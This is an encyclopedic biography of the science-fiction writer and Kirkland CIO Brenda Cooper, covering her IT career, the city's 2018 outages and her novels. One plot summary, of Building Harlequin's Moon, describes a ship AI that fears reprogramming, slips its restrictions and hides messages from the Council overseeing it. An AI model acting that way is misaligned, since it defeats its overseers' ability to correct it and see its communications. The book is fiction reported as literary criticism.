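# Brenda Cooper: science-fiction author, futurist and city technology executive

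## Work in aerospace, city government and construction technology

Brenda Cooper (born 1960) is an American science-fiction writer, futurist and technology executive. Futurists study and speak about possible futures, usually to help organisations plan, without claiming to predict what will happen. Cooper's computing career came first and remained her day job for decades. For many years she was chief information officer of Kirkland, Washington, a Seattle suburb of about 90,000 people, and wrote her fiction before work. Her first novel was a collaboration with Larry Niven. WordFire Press, one of her publishers, credits her with two Endeavour Awards, which honour distinguished science fiction or fantasy by authors from the Pacific Northwest.

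Cooper studied at California State University, Fullerton. Hieroglyph, an Arizona State University project that brought science-fiction writers and scientists together, lists her degree as a BA in management information systems, the study of how organisations use computers. Lifeboat Foundation's *Brenda Cooper*, an undated biography from a nonprofit on whose advisory board she sits, lists a BA in business with an emphasis in that subject, which is probably the same degree. Much later she earned a master of fine arts from Stonecoast, the University of Southern Maine's writing programme. At least one online biography still describes her as studying for it, but it is listed as finished in a WordFire Press biography whose newest book dates from 2018 and in XPRIZE's *Brenda Cooper*, a profile from a foundation that runs prize competitions.

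### Douglas Aircraft, Fullerton and Longview

Her first technology job was at Douglas Aircraft, the airliner maker. One of her projects there was in knowledge engineering, an early approach to AI in which people write experts' knowledge into a program as facts and rules. A knowledge engineer would ask an expert, such as a mechanic, how they reached a decision, and turn the answers into "if this, then that" rules.

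Suppose, to invent a case, that an aircraft has a hydraulic fault. The program holds three facts: the pressure is low, the fluid level is normal, and the pump has run for 6,000 hours. It also holds two rules:

- If the pressure is low and the fluid level is normal, then the pump is suspect.
- If the pump is suspect and has run for more than 5,000 hours, then replace it.

The program compares its facts with its rules. The first rule matches, so the program adds the fact that the pump is suspect. The second rule then matches, and the program recommends a new pump. It can also print the rules it used, so a mechanic can check the reasoning. But it doesn't learn from data. If the fluid level is low instead of normal, neither rule applies, and the program has no answer until somebody writes another rule.

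According to Hieroglyph, Cooper worked on some of the early efforts to apply knowledge engineering to aerospace. That description fits her age and the 1980s, when large companies were taking up such systems. The Lifeboat Foundation places the project "in the very early days of artificial intelligence research", which cannot be literally right because the field got its name in the mid-1950s, before she was born. No record has turned up of what the Douglas program did or when she worked there.

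The only source for Cooper's next job is a remark in *All posts by Brenda Cooper*, the archive of her columns for the webzine Futurismic. She wrote that her iPhone had more computing power than the room-sized computer she used to support the City of Fullerton, in California, but gave no dates or job title. The Lifeboat Foundation's biography omits Fullerton and says her public-sector work began in Longview, a small city in south-west Washington. She may have worked for Fullerton as a contractor, or the biographer may have counted only her unbroken run of city jobs.

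The biography gives Cooper seven years at Longview and, at the time of writing, seven at Kirkland, but "thirteen" in all, a difference that rounding could explain. It is less clear when the biography was written. It probably dates from the mid-2000s, because the main text mentions only one novel, *Building Harlequin's Moon* (2005), and a biographer writing much later would surely have mentioned the next ones. The book list at the end runs to 2015, which would put her arrival in Kirkland as late as 2008, but the list looks like a later addition. Counting back from the mid-2000s puts her in Longview from the early 1990s and in Kirkland from about 1999 or 2000, though a dated city record could overturn this inference. During these years she also sat on the long-term strategy team of a city she did not name, which is how she came to futurism.

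### Chief information officer of Kirkland

A chief information officer (CIO) is the executive responsible for an organisation's computers, networks, software and data. In a suburb of Kirkland's size, the CIO also directs the information technology (IT) department as one of several department heads, and spends a good deal of time on everyday matters such as servers and staffing.

*Kirkland City Council Meeting* (City of Kirkland, 2019), the papers for a council meeting on 2 January 2019, gives the best description of Cooper's department. In early 2018 the department had 31 people, including temporary staff, and the city had about 605 permanent employees. The IT staff, who included a videographer, answered the help desk, ran the email, telephones and network, and maintained the software for payroll, building permits and street maintenance. Another group maintained the geographic information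 system, which links the city's records to places on a map.

Cooper fitted her writing and futurist work around her technology job. She told the writer Cat Rambo in *Interview with SFWA member Brenda Cooper*, conducted for the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association in about 2010, that there was "great synergy" between the three. In Civilian Reader's *An Interview with Brenda Cooper* (2012), she said she wrote in the early mornings, before the day had tired her, and left design and distribution to publishers because she had a day job that she liked and that often took more than 40 hours a week.

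The Lifeboat Foundation lists municipal connectivity and regional collaboration on services as Cooper's technology interests. Kirkland's largest known project in either field involved both. In December 2003 the city signed an agreement with neighbouring Bellevue, the Lake Washington School District and the University of Washington to build fibre-optic lines together. According to the City of Kirkland's *Resolution R-4888*, the partners pooled money, existing fibre, underground conduit, rights of way and staff expertise. The participants signed a separate agreement for each new stretch of line that fixed the route, the budget, the lead agency, who owned which fibres and who would repair them, so the network had no single price.

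This suited four partners but became cumbersome as hospitals, colleges, school districts and other cities, including Seattle, joined and the group began to win grants that needed administering. By 2011 the list of prospective members had reached 18. On 6 September that year, Kirkland's council approved a plan to turn the arrangement into a public corporation, the Community Connectivity Consortium, with its own board. The corporation would be liable for its own debts, so creditors could not pursue the member cities. The council passed the ordinance creating it on 18 October (City of Kirkland, 2011). The consortium was meant to give public institutions a cheap and reliable network, and its stated purposes did not include selling internet access to households.

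It is unclear how much of this was Cooper's own work. She was CIO in the years before and after the vote, and probably in 2003 too, but the partners deserve at least as much credit. The same is true of the smaller deals in the City of Kirkland's *Interlocal Agreements*: one in May 2009 to connect Kirkland's network with Bellevue's, another that June with NORCOM, the area's emergency communications agency, and a contract with King County for network services in December 2010. Kirkland also supported its neighbours Northshore and Medina, and by 2018 this work took up the equivalent of nearly two full-time staff in its IT department.

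### The consultants' review and the outages of 2018

In September 2017 the city hired Point B, a Seattle consultancy, to help write a five-year technology plan. It was the department's third, after plans for 2001–2005 and 2007–2011. One consultant worked inside the department full-time until February 2018. Point B also compared Kirkland with cities of similar size, using figures from the research firm Gartner:

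| Measure | Kirkland | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| IT spending as a share of the city's operating costs | 5.9% | 6.2% |
| IT spending per city employee | $13,491 | $11,387 |
| IT staff as a share of all employees | 4.3% | 5.4% |

Kirkland bought more technology per employee than its peers and hired fewer people to look after it. Point B attributed this to a habit of lean staffing in every department and to the purchase of the two largest systems the department had ever installed, Lucity for maintenance management and Munis for finance.

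Point B's findings on Cooper's department were mixed. City staff praised the help desk and told the consultants that IT delivered "a very high quality product". Point B found the equipment "stable and well managed". But it also found managers who did not work well together, teams that kept to themselves, and supervisors so busy delivering projects that they had little time to lead. Much of the department's knowledge was not written down, and it had no real disaster plan. The city's server rooms were in Kirkland and neighboring Bellevue, so one regional catastrophe could destroy both.

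The resulting plan contained 102 initiatives. Its yearly totals for 2019 to 2023 add up to about $46.5 million, including about $34 million to maintain existing systems. That left about $12 million for new projects, roughly half of which was unfunded when Point B drew up the budget.

The systems later proved less stable than the praise had suggested. On 13 December 2018 Cooper sent the city manager a memo listing 15 failures and slowdowns since March. Six involved the old finance system, which Munis was about to replace. Only three people in the department had known how to maintain it, and all three left that year. In other incidents, a mistyped command took down the whole network for two hours in July, and a squirrel chewed through a fibre line in September, cutting off two buildings.

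The worst failure began on Sunday 21 October. Kirkland kept its email on two servers, each meant to take over if the other failed. Staff were copying data from one to the other to resynchronize them when three of the first server's five disks failed at once. The second server did not yet have a complete copy and could not take over. About half the city's email users, including the council, police and fire department, lost their mail. Staff tried and failed three times over 61 hours to restore the database from backup. They set up working mailboxes without the old messages only after the third failure, and later concluded they should have done this much sooner. Full service returned by 29 October, but mail from a 15-hour period that weekend was permanently lost.

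Cooper told the council that any one of the failures was typical of a complex operation, but that the number of them pointed to "systemic challenges". She blamed ageing equipment, staff turnover, too many projects without a pause, and a city that had grown faster than her department's methods. She was describing her own department, but her account overlaps heavily with what Point B had found months before. It differs mainly in emphasis, since she said little about the friction among managers, which the consultants had put near the top of their findings. She did attach their paper for the council to read.

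Cooper's remedy was a policy that she and the city manager called "ruthless prioritization". The department would postpone almost everything except keeping existing systems running, finishing the finance system and moving most of its servers to Microsoft's Azure cloud, where an earthquake in Kirkland would not damage them. The first three stages of the cloud move had finished on time and on budget. Cooper also proposed that a council committee discuss IT regularly, and she outlined requests for temporary staff.

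In January 2018 the analyst Brian Solis interviewed Cooper in *The Nexus of Digital, IT and Science Fiction in the Future of Work* about how slow-moving city governments could open themselves to new technology. She argued that people who push for change must also deal with the fear of it. Eleven months later, she warned the council in her memo that the amount of change in her own department was "destabilizing". The plan did have a heading for work on the future, which covered training in data analysis, planning for "smart city" technology and three-dimensional maps, but Cooper described it as "appropriately the smallest area of effort".

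### Leaving Kirkland, and the construction job

The memo is also the latest dated evidence of Cooper in the post. The earliest is a February 2009 biography, Cavalcade of Authors' *Brenda Cooper*. In between, Hieroglyph's *Featured Contributor* called her the current CIO in May 2013, and a City of Kirkland distribution list from August 2017 has her as director of information technology, the job's other title. So she held the post for nearly ten years at least, and for close to twenty if she arrived around 2000.

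Cooper left her job with the City of Kirkland sometime after December 2018, but the exact date is not known. A WordFire Press biography that seems to date from about 2018 still lists her in the job. City of Kirkland's *Information Technology* lists both of her old titles under Smitha Krishnan, who managed the Munis project and became the department's deputy director in 2018.

The only source for Cooper's construction work is XPRIZE's later profile, *Brenda Cooper*, which mentions a book from August 2025. It describes her as having worked "in local government and construction as a technology leader", but gives no construction employer or dates. The job probably followed Kirkland, since none of the earlier biographies mentions construction. She may still work in technology, as her own website, which features the 2025 book, describes her as someone who "also works in technology".

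## Stories with Larry Niven and the early novels, to 2014

Larry Niven (born 1938) is an American writer best known for *Ringworld* (1970), a novel about an artificial ring around a star, and for fiction that stays close to known physics. Tor Publishing Group credits him with five Hugos and a Nebula, the field's main awards. Locus' *Larry Niven* (2009) lists books he co-wrote from 1971 onward, including one with Cooper.

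### From a class exercise to "Ice and Mirrors"

Cooper sent her first story to *Asimov's*, a leading science-fiction magazine, when she was nineteen, and got an encouraging rejection. She then raised a child, wrote poetry and took her business degree, and did not try to publish prose again until she was about 36. In *Author Interview Series #24* (Heermann, 2008), she says that a "lifewriting" class with her friend Steven Barnes, a novelist who had written several books with Niven, convinced her that fretting about not writing would never get her published. She signed up for a course at the local junior college, and felt allowed to write because it was now homework.

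She showed one of her stories from the course to Niven, who "could see how to fix it". Together they expanded its eight pages into a novelette, "Ice and Mirrors", which made the cover of *Asimov's* and was her first professional publication. When she found it on sale in a Barnes & Noble, she went out to her car and cried. Niven reprinted the story in his collection *Scatterbrain* (2003), along with a discussion he and Cooper had about it. A later collection, *Stars and Gods* (2010), has three more of their joint stories, "Choosing Life", "Free Floaters" and "Finding Myself", and Cooper's 2000 interview with Niven.

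Cooper told Heermann that Niven was "brilliant and sweet, if sometimes a tough teacher". Niven said in Fantastic Reviews' *Author Interview* that collaboration depends on "mutual respect" and on talking a story through until both writers know it by heart. MetaStellar's *Ringworld the television series, and Larry Niven’s tips on working with co-authors* quotes him as saying of his collaborators that "in most cases, they find me", which is roughly what happened with Cooper.

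The division of work on "Ice and Mirrors" is fairly clear. Cooper wrote the draft, Niven saw what was wrong with it, and they expanded it together. It is less clear who contributed what to their one novel. Will (2005), in *Building Harlequin's Moon by Cooper and Niven*, a blog review by a reader of nearly all Niven's books, guessed from the style and Cooper's acknowledgments that most of it was hers. Sam (2013), in *Sam reviews*, credited Niven with the orbital mechanics and planetary engineering, and Cooper with the "humanism and futurism". Both guesses are plausible, but Cooper and Niven talked a story out until they knew it by heart, so they may not know themselves who had which idea.

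### *Building Harlequin's Moon*

The colonists in *Building Harlequin's Moon* (2005) have fled a solar system full of rogue AIs, human-machine hybrids and runaway nanotechnology. They plan to make a distant planet, Ymir, habitable and live there with little advanced technology. Macmillan describes this as a utopian society that would limit intelligent machines. The colonists lose contact with home during the voyage, which suggests that civilisation there has fallen and that their fear was reasonable.

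A design flaw forces their ship, the *John Glenn*, to burn nearly all its antimatter fuel to reach a nearer star, orbited by a gas giant called Harlequin. To leave, they need to make more antimatter in a huge particle collider, but they lack the solid ground and large workforce needed to build one. They crash Harlequin's small moons together into a big one, Selene, and spend 60,000 years giving it air, seas and living things, with almost everyone in suspended animation. Then they raise children on Selene to build the collider.

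The children, known as the Moon Born, are at the bottom of a rigid hierarchy. Five people form the High Council, a few dozen more have the privileges of Council members, and most of the colonists from Earth are still frozen and have few rights. Rachel, a bright Moon Born girl, becomes the protégée of Gabriel, the Council member in charge of terraforming, who takes her up to the ship. Nobody has told her people that the ship has no room for them and will leave once they have filled its tanks, but Rachel works this out on board. Selene will support life for only a century or two after that.

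On the ship, Rachel also meets Astronaut, the AI that calculates its orbits. The High Council distrusts Astronaut and restricts it severely, but cannot fly the ship without it. The restrictions fail partly because Astronaut is more self-aware than the Council suspects, and afraid of being reprogrammed. They also fail because it handles the ship's communications, so it can hide Rachel's messages to her friends from the people who would stop them. Later some of those friends, acting on a grievance, break the Council's rules by installing a secret copy of Astronaut, called Vassal, in a crashed landing craft on Selene.

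Astronaut's disobedience does little harm in the story, and it helps Rachel learn about democracy and passive resistance, which she teaches to the next generation alongside the official lessons. This does not amount to a case for freeing AIs, because the story never shows an AI whose aims conflict with those of the sympathetic characters. Astronaut is in much the same position as the Moon Born. The Council made or keeps both for their labour, tells them only what the work requires, and fears what they might do if they knew more.

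The Moon Born have a strong case because they never agreed to the project, they do the dangerous work, and an accident while refining antimatter could kill everyone on Selene. The Council has a case too, because the sleepers set out for Ymir and can't get there without fuel. After a Council member shoots one of the Moon Born, Andrew, Rachel's childhood enemy, leads a revolt and takes a hostage. A radiation flare from the star then drives both sides into the same shelter, and Rachel steps in to end the fighting. To settle the conflict, the colonists agree to refine the antimatter at a safe distance and to leave behind enough technology, including the copy of Astronaut, for Selene to survive.

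This delays the ship by about two centuries. The delay is short for people who have already slept through most of 60,000 years, and it makes the moral problem easier than it first looked. If the ship had needed the fuel within a decade, or if Selene had been past saving, somebody would have had to lose. The Moon Born do not get places on the ship either, though by the end they have less reason to want them.

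Reviewers disagreed about how well this worked. Publishers Weekly praised the complicated characters in *Building Harlequin's Moon*, "particularly the AI", but thought the story lost some emotional credibility in a "compressed climax". Kirkus Reviews liked many of the details but found the setup far-fetched and the story "entirely predictable". In reader reviews, Sam counted it among the best science-fiction novels of the decade and thought the women especially well drawn, while Will said he might never have picked it up without Niven's name on the cover. The collaboration presumably helped Cooper, then a new novelist, find readers. *Utopia Lost and Found* (2014), another reader's review, described the book as an example of a utopian plan that goes wrong from the start.

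### The Silver Ship series

Cooper's first solo novel, *The Silver Ship and the Sea* (2007), is about prejudice against genetically altered people and is narrated by one of them, Chelo Lee. The colonists of the planet Fremont want to remain unmodified humans. Years earlier they won a war against genetically altered settlers, who left six children behind when they lost. Chelo and her brother Joseph, two of the six, grow up among people who killed altered settlers and lost family to them. Joseph can sense the data flowing through the colony's networks and helps defend it from the planet's dangers, so the colonists depend on an ability they wish did not exist. The *John Glenn*'s leaders are in much the same position with Astronaut. The silver ship stands unused on a nearby plain, and the children could leave in it if they learned to fly it.

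The six must decide whether to earn a place in the colony or leave it, and they do not all agree. In *Reading the Wind* (2008), Joseph has gone to the world their parents came from, where alteration is normal, and learns of a plan to send mercenaries against Fremont, where Chelo remains. *Wings of Creation* (2009) takes the family to Lopali, whose winged people cannot have children without help from the engineers who designed them. In the first book unaltered people mistreat altered ones, while on Lopali the trouble comes from the engineers, who have made a people they can control.

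Cooper told Heermann in 2008 that she had planned four books. Tor published the first three, and WordFire Press published the last, *The Making War*, in October 2020, about 13 years after the series began.

The first book was the best received. Booklist, the American Library Association's review magazine, chose it as one of its adult books for young adults and found in it "a strong message about the evils of prejudice", a line that Fairwood Press' *When Mothers Dream* reprints. Cooper intended the message, telling Heermann that she wanted to "start conversations about genetic engineering and prejudice". *Brenda Cooper Titles*, a page in the awards database SFADB, lists the book as a nominee for the Hal Clement Award for young-adult science fiction. In *Analog*, Richard Foss criticised the pacing of *Reading the Wind*.

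### The Endeavour Award

*The Silver Ship and the Sea* also won Cooper her first Endeavour Award, in 2008. Some sources date the award to 2007, an easy mistake because it goes to books from the previous year and Cooper's came out in 2007. Locus Online's *Endeavour Award winner* (2008), dated 22 November, reported that the award had been announced the night before at OryCon, a science-fiction convention in Oregon. OSFCI, the convention's parent organisation, also lists the book as the 2008 winner, and SFADB's *Endeavour Award* gives the 2007 prize to Robin Hobb's *Forest Mage*.

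The prize is open to novels and single-author collections, and in 2008 it came with $1,000 and an etched glass plaque. Thirty-seven books competed that year. Seven readers, drawn at random from a larger panel, scored every entry, and three professional writers or editors picked the winner from the five highest-scoring books. The finalists included Cooper's book and Ursula K. Le Guin's *Powers*, which later won a Nebula.

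One of the three judges was Steven Barnes, Cooper's friend and former teacher, who also presented the award. Such overlaps must be hard to avoid among the region's small group of science-fiction writers, and readers had already put the book in the top five before the judges chose. Still, the connection is relevant to anyone who treats the prize as a wholly independent verdict.

### Short fiction and two stories of 2010

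By September 2008 Cooper had sold between twenty and thirty stories (she gave Heermann both figures in the same interview). All her sales, including novels, did not add up to a year's income with benefits, so she kept the Kirkland job. Some of the stories were fantasy. A book-review site at the University of York lists five, from 2003 to 2010, in anthologies set in Mercedes Lackey's invented land of Valdemar. Her most successful early story was "Savant Songs" (*Analog*, December 2004), about an autistic physicist and parallel universes. It reached the shortlist for the Theodore Sturgeon Memorial Award, a prize for short science fiction, and two anthologies reprinted it.

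"The Robot's Girl" appeared in *Analog* in April 2010. A couple move in near a house where a girl lives with robots that guard, teach and look after her. She never goes outside, and no other human visits. The woman becomes obsessed with finding out why. Her boyfriend, who narrates, helps mainly so that they can return to their old life. The girl's human guardian appears only at the end, and the outcome leaves none of the characters entirely happy.

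The robots look after the girl competently, so the neighbouring couple can't simply report neglect. But she lacks human company, and they have to decide whether that harms her enough to justify interfering with another household. Slaughter, in *Analog, April 2010*, found the robots the most interesting characters and the couple deeper than the girl, but called the story slow and "overly descriptive". *Analog Science Fiction and Fact* (2012), a review of the whole issue on the blog Dreaming About Other Worlds, described the story as "sad and frustrating" in the way Cooper intended. *Analog*'s readers voted it fourth among the year's novelettes. The magazine printed the title as "The Robots' Girl", but later editions use "The Robot's Girl". Author Wars' *The Robot's Girl* lists reprints up to 2023.

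"My Father's Singularity", which the online magazine *Clarkesworld* published in June 2010, uses the futurist idea of the singularity, a hypothetical point at which technology, usually AI, changes life so fast and so deeply that nobody beforehand could have understood the result. Paul, the narrator, grows up on an apple farm in the Pacific Northwest with a father who reads old science fiction. "You will live forever," his father tells him on the porch, happy for his son and sad for himself.

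Storms wreck the apples in five years out of seven, and Paul leaves for Seattle to earn money. He becomes a doctor with implants, a research staff and treatments that slow ageing. He loves the farm but can never bear to stay more than a day. Mona, a girl he liked as a boy, stays behind and grows old, and he realises late that he could have shared what he had with her. When his father's mind fails, Paul brings him to the city for a treatment that nearly always works, but it fails, and his father no longer knows him. Paul thinks of the dementia as a singularity too, which his father has crossed in the other direction.

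Readers discussed the story in 2010 in *Short Story Club*, run by Vector, the British Science Fiction Association's journal. The physicist Chad Orzel thought it excellent, but warned that he was not objective because he had left a small town himself. Many other readers were less moved. Several said that it barely needed to be science fiction, because with present-day devices in place of its medical gadgets it would be a story about putting a parent in a home. Orzel replied that this was the point, because Paul has gone through the change his father promised and "it doesn't look singular from the inside". Another reader objected that personal aircraft and medical nanomachines are the future people already expect, whereas a singularity should be beyond their understanding.

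Orzel's view is more persuasive. An ordinary story about an ageing parent would not have the father's prophecy, which comes true in a way that separates the two men for good. But several of the critics noticed a weakness in the ending. Paul's medicine has to fail for the story to work, and the only reason given is that "some minds can't accept the changes we can make". The financial details are also unconvincing. One reader pointed out that a farm could hardly survive on two harvests in seven years, or run on what Paul spends on a concert and dinner. The editor Gardner Dozois nevertheless chose the story for his annual *Year's Best Science Fiction*, and Worlds Without End's *My Father's Singularity* lists two further reprints, one of them in Cooper's own 2015 collection, *Cracking the Sky*.

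### *Mayan December* and Ruby's Song

*Mayan December* (2011) takes place in December 2012, when a cycle of the ancient Maya calendar ended and some people expected the world to end too. Alice Cameron, an archaeologist who studies Maya astronomy, is in Yucatán with her young daughter Nixie as scientists, politicians and believers gather for the date. Nixie begins to slip into the Maya past, and Alice has to choose between her training and the evidence Nixie brings back. Cooper had finished the novel by 2008, when she joked to Heermann that it might have to become alternate history if it didn't sell soon. Prime Books published it about a year before the date in the story. No substantial review has turned up.

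In the same interview, Cooper said she had been studying Eva Perón, the actress who rose from poverty to become Argentina's first lady, and was fascinated by how Perón "inspired so much adoration and hatred at once". She expected to write a character like Perón some day. That character became Ruby Martin, the heroine of *The Creative Fire* (2012) and *The Diamond Deep* (2013), a pair of novels called Ruby's Song.

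*The Creative Fire* takes its title from a generation ship, whose voyage lasts so long that people are born and die aboard. Ruby repairs robots on the lowest level of a strict class system, under guards who can do more or less as they like. An accident breaks open the barriers between levels and shows her how the others live. She has a remarkable singing voice and uses it to turn the workers' anger into a movement. Her allies include an ageing and unreliable AI. As in *Building Harlequin's Moon*, a labouring class keeps a ship going for people who tell it very little, but Ruby is far more ambitious than Rachel. She wants fame as well as justice, and it is not always clear which she is pursuing.

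In *The Diamond Deep*, the ship reaches its home system, where generations have also passed. The system is rich and crowded, with technology far ahead of anything aboard. The travellers arrive at a vast space station whose inhabitants have little use for them. Ruby has won the revolution on the ship, but the ship is now almost worthless. Her people have to bargain for air, work and legal standing in an economy they don't understand, and the main thing she has left to trade is the fame that helped her against the guards.

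Locus wrote that *The Creative Fire* kept "lots of the glorious old props" of the generation-ship story while adding "a new strain of social justice". Fairwood Press quotes the review to sell Cooper's later work, so it picked a favourable passage. Cooper returned to the same universe in *Edge of Dark* (2015), set well after Ruby's time.

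## Novels and stories about AI and climate, 2015 to 2026

The AI in *Building Harlequin's Moon* was a captive, and its wishes happened to suit the sympathetic characters. Ten years later Cooper wrote about AIs that are far more powerful than people and keep their plans secret. *Edge of Dark* (2015) and *Spear of Light* (2016), which Pyr published as a pair called The Glittering Edge, are set in the same solar system as Ruby's Song. Most people there live on huge space stations, and the largest, the Diamond Deep, dominates the economy. Lym is the one planet with much wild nature left. Earlier generations wrecked it, and a small population is now rewilding it, returning farmed or settled land to a wild state.

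### The return of the Next

Centuries before *Edge of Dark* begins, the people of this system outlawed "the marriage of mind and machine" and banished the offenders to its outer edge, expecting them to die in the cold and dark. The exiles thrived and now call themselves the Next. Reviewers disagree about what the Next originally were. Truesdale, in *Edge of Dark by Brenda Cooper*, takes them to be AIs that people had built, while Mogsy (2015), in *Book Review*, writes that they were all once living people. The wording of the ban favours Mogsy's account, since a law against ordinary robots would probably not refer to a marriage of mind and machine.

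The Next announce their return by stealing a research station, High Sweet Home, from its orbit. They kill most of the people aboard and copy the minds of a few into robots that resemble them, killing the original bodies. The Next use these robots, called soulbots, as envoys. One is Chrystal, a scientist who worked on new animals and food crops. Her two husbands and her wife become soulbots with her. Afterwards the four can enter each other's thoughts and perceptions, which they call "braiding", and Chrystal can remember exactly what her friend Nona was wearing when they met as children.

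Charlie Jane Anders, reviewing the novel for Gizmodo in *Here's A Book That Adds a Fascinating New Dimension to Posthuman Space Opera*, noticed that Chrystal always sees herself as a murder victim. That position is hard to defend. If the robot is Chrystal, then she is alive, and what the Next did to her was terrible but not quite murder. If Chrystal is dead, the robot is someone else who has inherited her memories and her grievance. She could answer that killing a person's body without asking is murder whatever happens to the mind. Her case is even harder to make because she can be copied. An enemy of the Next destroys Chrystal at the end of the first book, and a new copy appears in the second.

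The Next want the sunlight and resources of the inner system, as well as land on Lym, but they won't say what the land is for. They barely understand ordinary people any more. They would be very bad neighbours for Lym because, according to Gizmodo, they see no value in nature or animals.

### Resisting, bargaining and joining

Charlie Windar, a ranger who has spent his life restoring Lym, bargains with the Next because he can see no other way to save it. Nona Hall, a biology teacher from the Diamond Deep with rich relatives and some training in diplomacy, does the same. She has come to Lym to bury her parents' ashes and see a sky for the first time. After a system-wide vote, Charlie negotiates a treaty that gives the Next part of the planet. They promise not to harm anyone who doesn't attack them. In *Spear of Light*, they build a city called Nexity and a wall around their territory, and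 Charlie's neighbours blame him for the treaty, the city and the wall.

The Shining Revolution would rather destroy Lym than share it. Its leaders, Nayli and Vadim, are a couple, and Nayli destroyed Chrystal. Cooper tells part of the second book from Nayli's point of view. Skiffy and Fanty's *Book Review* calls this the novel's most intriguing perspective because it gives depth to people whose methods are often deplorable.

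Conversion is painful and sometimes fatal, but other people keep volunteering for it because it offers something close to immortality. Cooper shows the appeal mainly through Yi, one of Chrystal's husbands. The Next converted him by force too, but he is eager to find out what he can become. Jason, her other husband, still misses being human.

Cooper presents all these positions, but the contest between them is uneven. As one Goodreads reader pointed out, the Next are so strong that the choice between war and some kind of accommodation is clear from the outset. Charlie is right to bargain because he would lose a war. If the Shining Revolution had had a fair chance of winning, Cooper would have had to show whether living beside the Next was worth choosing for its own sake. The long delay in *Building Harlequin's Moon* similarly made that book's moral problem easier.

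Yi leads a party of humans and machines into forgotten caves and facilities far below Lym's surface to look for the origins of the Next. LeFebvre (2016), in *Spear of Light*, writes that they find some answers but mostly more questions. Reviewers avoided giving away the discovery, which involves the very distant past and explains why the Next came and what they were after. According to Skiffy and Fanty, it gives humans and machines reason to hope, though it doesn't settle whether a soulbot is the person it remembers being.

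Readers on Goodreads were divided about this ending. Several said it surprised them, and a few found it rushed. One thought it solved a puzzle that had seemed secondary. Another, who loved both books, saw no good reason for the Next to have kept their purpose secret. That is a serious objection, because much of the fear on Lym comes from not knowing what the Next are doing there, and the Next could have ended that fear by explaining themselves.

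### What reviewers made of the pair

*Edge of Dark* got some of the best and worst reviews of Cooper's career. Mogsy read it in two days, and Gizmodo called it "a fascinating new approach" to a crowded subject. In a column for Kirkus Reviews, the bloggers Thea James and Ana Grilo considered Chrystal's story the heart of the book. They gave the novel seven out of ten but warned that its pace was slow. SFcrowsnest's review made the same complaint more strongly, blaming Nona's lack of purpose for leaving the other characters with little to do for nearly a third of the novel. Readers also complained of missing words, jumbled sentences and, in one place, the wrong character's name.

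Publishers Weekly's review of *Edge of Dark* was hostile. It called the politics "muddled" and the characters undeveloped. It also found it contradictory that Chrystal still feels pain in a machine body, and that the invaders are all-powerful and indifferent to human life yet willing to sign treaties. These aren't really contradictions, since a copied mind might well keep its capacity for pain, and an invader can prefer a treaty if war would wreck what it came for, as a war over Lym might have done. The magazine had a stronger complaint, that Cooper never makes clear whether the Next need warmth, energy or matter. Two readers on Goodreads found that the robots seem to run without any outside source of energy, which breaks the laws of thermodynamics and also undermines their motive, since machines that need no fuel have little reason to fight their way back to the sun.

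Truesdale admired the novel and described it as a story of good and evil "writ large". He argued that the ancestors were wrong to exile the machines when they could have destroyed them, and that compassion for an enemy can be a fatal flaw. But leaving someone to die slowly in the dark is a strange sort of compassion, and Truesdale himself wondered whether the ancestors had merely wanted to keep the killing out of sight. The sequel, which he had not seen, makes his reading harder to sustain. Its main antagonists are the people who want to destroy the exiled machines, and Skiffy and Fanty judged that it favors the transhumans.

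The second book was somewhat less popular with readers who had liked the ideas in the first. In Speculative Herald's *Spear of Light by Brenda Cooper* (2016), the reviewer was disappointed that the question of what makes someone human "took a back seat to the plot". In a longer Goodreads review, the same reviewer noted that even Chrystal's family hardly seem bothered by her replacement. This was a missed opportunity, because a second Chrystal is the sharpest test Cooper had set up for that question.

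*Edge of Dark* won Cooper her second Endeavour Award in 2016, according to her Goodreads biography. It was also nominated for the Philip K. Dick Award, a US prize for science fiction first published in the country as a paperback original, according to Fantasy Book Cafe. A reader's review from March 2016 dates the nomination to 2015, the year the book came out. Open Road Media says Cooper was also nominated for the Canopus Award, which honours writing about interstellar travel, but doesn't name the work or the year. Her generation-ship novel *The Creative Fire* is the most likely candidate.

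### *Wilders* and *Keepers*

Cooper next moved rewilding from Lym to Earth in *Wilders* (2017) and *Keepers* (2018), a pair called Project Earth, also from Pyr. Past generations have come close to ruining the planet, and most Americans now live in a few megacities. One of them, Seacouver, has absorbed Seattle, Vancouver and the towns between. It has more than seven million people, a dome that controls the weather, gardens on the sides of its skyscrapers, and a basic income for everyone in return for light chores. Its people are lonely, and many spend their time in augmented reality, which lays computer images over what they see, so a jog in the park can include monsters or cheering crowds.

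Coryn Williams and her older sister Lou grow up in Seacouver. On the day Coryn is due to graduate from junior high school, their parents kill themselves together, and the girls go to an orphanage. Lou leaves the city as soon as she can to join a rewilding crew. She sends home cheerful letters, and when Coryn turns 18, she walks out of the city to find her. The letters made Lou's life sound better than it is. Coryn finds violence and religious cults outside, and Lou won't say what she is doing.

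The restoration depends on organisations called Foundations, which supply people and other resources to help the Ecobots, large robots that work on the land, according to a Skiffy and Fanty review of *Wilders*. Lou therefore works for a non-governmental organisation, and it doesn't seem to be a good employer. Kirkus Reviews noted that her bosses manipulate her into rash action without her realising it, and Publishers Weekly (2017) mentioned factions double-crossing each other for money and power. This is a plausible weakness in the scheme, because crews far from any city have to trust whoever sends the supplies, and few outsiders can check what they are doing.

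Coryn travels with Paula, her companion robot. In the city, Paula helped her through school, kept her safe and coached her for marathons, according to Margins' *Wilders*. Murray, in a favourable *Foreword* review also titled *Wilders*, calls Paula a surrogate parent as well. Outside the city, Paula protects Coryn but also puts her in danger, because she is Coryn's most valuable possession and some of the people they meet would kill to steal the robot.

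In "The Robot's Girl", the neighbours wonder whether a child can grow up properly with only machines for company. Coryn's upbringing partly answers that question. The robot Paula did not raise her from birth but has been the steadiest adult in her life, and Coryn is loyal, fit and determined. She is also badly informed about the world outside, though the city is at least as much to blame for that as Paula.

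In *Keepers* the sisters have made up. Lou stays in the wild with her protector, Shuska, and a biologist, Matchiko, and tries to save some reintroduced wolves. Coryn works in the city for a woman who holds great power behind the scenes. Their opponents are the Returners, who want the old way of life back and threaten both the city and the wild. Pyr's *Keepers* describes them as preferring "the toxic past to the difficult present" and as caring more for private property than for the public good.

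That description is somewhat unfair to them. KUOW's *Welcome to SeaCouver! Envisioning the Northwest of the future*, which introduces a reading Cooper gave in August 2018, mentions that people in this world "have been forced to leave rural lands" to save the planet. Anyone forced off a family farm has a grievance, even if the move was necessary. Both sides had a case in *Building Harlequin's Moon*, but in Project Earth the people with the best case against the new order seem to appear mostly as raiders and plotters, which makes the policy easier to admire than it should be.

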